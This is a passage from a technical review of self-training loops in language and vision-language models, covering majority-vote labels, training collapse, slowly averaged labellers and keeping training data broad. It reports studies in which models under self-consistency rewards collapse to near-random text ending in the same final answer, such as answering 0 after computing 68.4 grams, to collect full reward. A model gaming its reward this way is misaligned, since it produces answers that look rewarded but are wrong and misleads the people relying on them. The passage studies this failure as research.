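The first is always positive and the second always negative. If the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.8, training raises the score for "horse" with a strength of 0.16, whatever animal the image shows. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that the probability of the model's top answer goes to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

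This can still work for a while, because common answers are often correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, using the most common of 32 answers to each problem as the label. When trained on either of two collections of mathematics problems, the model did about as well on new competition problems as one trained with the correct answers. When trained on a harder third collection, DAPO, it did about as well at first, but its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Performance also collapsed when training on one of the easier collections continued beyond two passes.

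When the model collapsed, its agreement with itself rose sharply. It had learnt to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives another example, in which Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel and received the full reward both times.

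These loops collapsed even though their questions were real and stayed the same, so keeping real inputs does not prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far earlier findings on model collapse apply to reinforcement learning. A caption loss on self-generated labels does not explicitly reward agreement, but answering "0" to every problem is like captioning every image "a photo", which trivially satisfies a consistency penalty.

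Three remedies helped. Early stopping, using a labelled held-out set of 1% of the problems, ended training near the model's peak performance. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Generating the majority-answer labels once, with the model before training, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, so updating the labels added risk without an obvious benefit in this experiment.

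### Vision-language models that write their own questions

In several recent methods, a vision-language model writes both the questions and the answers for unlabelled images. *VisPlay* (2025) splits one model into a questioner and an answerer, and uses the majority answer as the label. Over three rounds, the estimated accuracy of these labels fell from 72% to 61%. Harder questions are enough to explain this drop without errors building up, because the questioner learns to ask questions that the answerer is unsure about. Over the same period, the answerer's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% to 49%.

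However, VisPlay's overall gains stalled. *EVE* (2026) compares it with a method that gets its feedback from running code that transforms the images. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, took this approach further with a method called VQS. The model first describes each image as a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions. Programs written by people then turn the record into a question and compute the answer, and the model checks each fact the program used.

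| Method and model | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay, Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.48 | 67.63 | 67.45 | 67.69 |
| EVE, Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.48 | 67.46 | 68.21 | 68.43 |
| VQS, Qwen3-VL-2B | 59.22 | 62.40 | 62.63 | 63.06 |

The first two rows are averages over the same benchmarks, and the third uses different ones. VisPlay made almost all of its progress in the first round, while the two methods with computed answers kept improving. The later gains are small, though, between 0.2 and 0.8 points. VQS also adds each round's questions to those from earlier rounds, in line with the advice to accumulate data, but Heakl and colleagues report no run that discards the old questions.

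People also checked the answers to 500 questions. Majority voting kept 92% of the questions and got 76.4% of those right, while VQS kept 76% and got 94.4% of those right. That is about 350 correct and 110 wrong answers for voting, compared with 360 correct and 20 wrong for VQS. The VQS labels still depend on what the model detects in the image, but they are more accurate because the model supplies only small facts and a program does the counting and comparing.

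The share of wrong labels doesn't predict the damage by itself. When Heakl and colleagues skipped the step that trains the model to write better records, 13.2% of the answers were wrong, and training on them lowered the 2B model's score from 59.2 to 58.0. VisPlay raised the same model's score by 0.26 points, although voting produces far more than 13.2% wrong labels. One possible reason is that a majority label repeats the answer the model already gives most often and so changes little, while a faulty record can introduce a new mistake.

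Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, found a clearer decline. The task was to name features of products in shop photographs, such as the pattern on a shoe, and the test labels were checked by hand. A model with 3 billion parameters, first tuned on a few labels from GPT-4o-mini, scored 75.1%. It then trained repeatedly on the majority of its own seven answers:

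| Unlabelled products | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on majority answers | 78.5% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| DPO, majority answers preferred | 81.6% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.7% |

The two rows use the same kind of label, but their results move in opposite directions. DPO adds rejected answers and a fixed reference model, and either could explain the difference, since Kulkarni does not test them separately. The result suggests that noisy majority labels need not make repeated retraining fail if the loss keeps the model close to a reference model or gives it rejected answers to compare with the preferred ones.

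Some models keep improving over several rounds of retraining. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a vision-language model to compare answers, using examples the model had made itself. The first round improved it by about 10% on average and later rounds by about 3% each. On two tasks, selecting examples by majority vote worked better than selecting them by the correct answer, partly because voting kept more examples.

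### Adversarial training as a fast loop

If the labeller changes during adversarial training, the same loop of relabelling and retraining runs in much shorter rounds. Hu and colleagues' model finished a full round of training before it wrote new captions. In AdPO, each update to the encoder can affect the captions for the next batch. Assuming 128 photographs per batch, two passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs take about 20,000 updates. Each update changes the labels very little, but the changes add up if they are in the same direction.

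Let $d_t$ be how far the model's answers on clean images have moved from the original model's after *t* steps, and $\ell_t$ how far the labeller's have. Suppose that training on attacked images pushes the clean answers by *g* at every step, and that the labels pull them back towards the labeller with strength η:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + g - \eta\,(d_t - \ell_t)$$

A frozen labeller has $\ell_t = 0$. When the current model writes the labels, $\ell_t = d_t$ and the pull vanishes. A third option is a slow average, in which the labeller's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the model's at each step. A developer can also let the current model write the labels and add a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model. With invented values of 0.001 for *g* and 0.01 for η, an average that moves 0.1% of the way per step, and a penalty a tenth as strong as the labels' pull, the drift is:

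| Labeller | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Current model with a weak reference penalty | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Slow average | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Frozen copy | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the slow average, the model still drifts, but in the long run it moves at one eleventh of the speed that it would with its own current labels. The penalty limits how far the model can drift, but a weak penalty still lets it drift a long way. Shafayat and colleagues used such a penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and their model still collapsed.

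The frozen copy looks best here only because the calculation counts all change as bad. If the original model labels a mule as a horse, the frozen copy repeats that error at every step, and pulls the model back towards it if other training has taught the model the difference. A labeller that is updated along with the model can pass on what the model has learnt.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on text-only mathematics using majority answers from a separate labeller, which was either frozen or a slow average of the model in training. Across two models, two training sets and eight benchmarks, the slow average did better in 29 of 32 comparisons and worse in two. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO problems, accuracy on school mathematics was 94.0% with the slow average and 88.4% with the frozen labeller. Training with the slow average stayed stable, but training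 collapsed on both training sets when the rewards came from the current model's own majority answers.

The labeller in those experiments also served as the reference model for the penalty, so freezing it held the model back in two ways. The speed of the average matters too. Zhang and colleagues began with a labeller that moved 1% of the way towards the model at each step, which halves the gap in about 70 steps. They slowed it to 0.01%, which takes about 7,000 steps, so it was nearly frozen by the end. Hübotter and colleagues' slowly changing teachers had also done slightly better than a frozen one and far better than the current model. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) describes a method called MUST, which uses a slow average of a vision-language model to label images.

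AdPO takes its labels from the current version of the model and also uses the reference model in DPO's loss. Its labeller may have become less accurate during training, because the small model that writes the captions lost 4.3 points on clean VQAv2 questions. If its captions also got worse, the later labels were less accurate than the earlier ones. Running AdPO with captions from a frozen copy would show whether this matters.

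### Keeping the training data broad

Repeated retraining can also harm a model by narrowing its training data, even if every label is right. Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, studied this in a vision-language-action model, which takes images and instructions and produces robot movements. In a simulator, they found moments when the robot was likely to need help and collected demonstrations from an expert of how to finish the task from there, so the model did not generate these labels itself.

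The scores below are success rates over 50 attempts per task. Of the ten tasks, five had new demonstrations and five did not.

| Training data | All tasks | Tasks with new demonstrations | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| New demonstrations only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New demonstrations and all earlier data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| New demonstrations and earlier data for the same five tasks | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |

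Training only on the recoveries made the model much worse even at the tasks they came from, presumably because recoveries start in the middle of a task and the model lost the ability to begin one. Adding the earlier data prevented this. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the second and third rows also differ in how Karli and Fitzgerald rescaled the robot's measurements. With the original scaling in both cases, the success rate was 28.4% with recoveries alone and 61.6% with the earlier data added. Adding the earlier data still prevented the forgetting, but it no longer clearly improved on the original model.

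Much smaller updates also limited the forgetting, with 62.8% success on recoveries alone, but the model then learnt little from them. The last row of the table shows that keeping earlier data for five tasks did not fully protect the other five.

Adversarial training narrows the data in a similar way if it uses only attacked images, or only photographs whose labels pass a strict filter. A broad set of clean images with the original model's captions would serve the same purpose as the earlier data. *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025) takes a related precaution in ordinary training by mixing the model's generated examples with LLaVA-1.5's original instruction data before retraining. This brings back labels from people and other models, which captions from a frozen copy of the original model would not.
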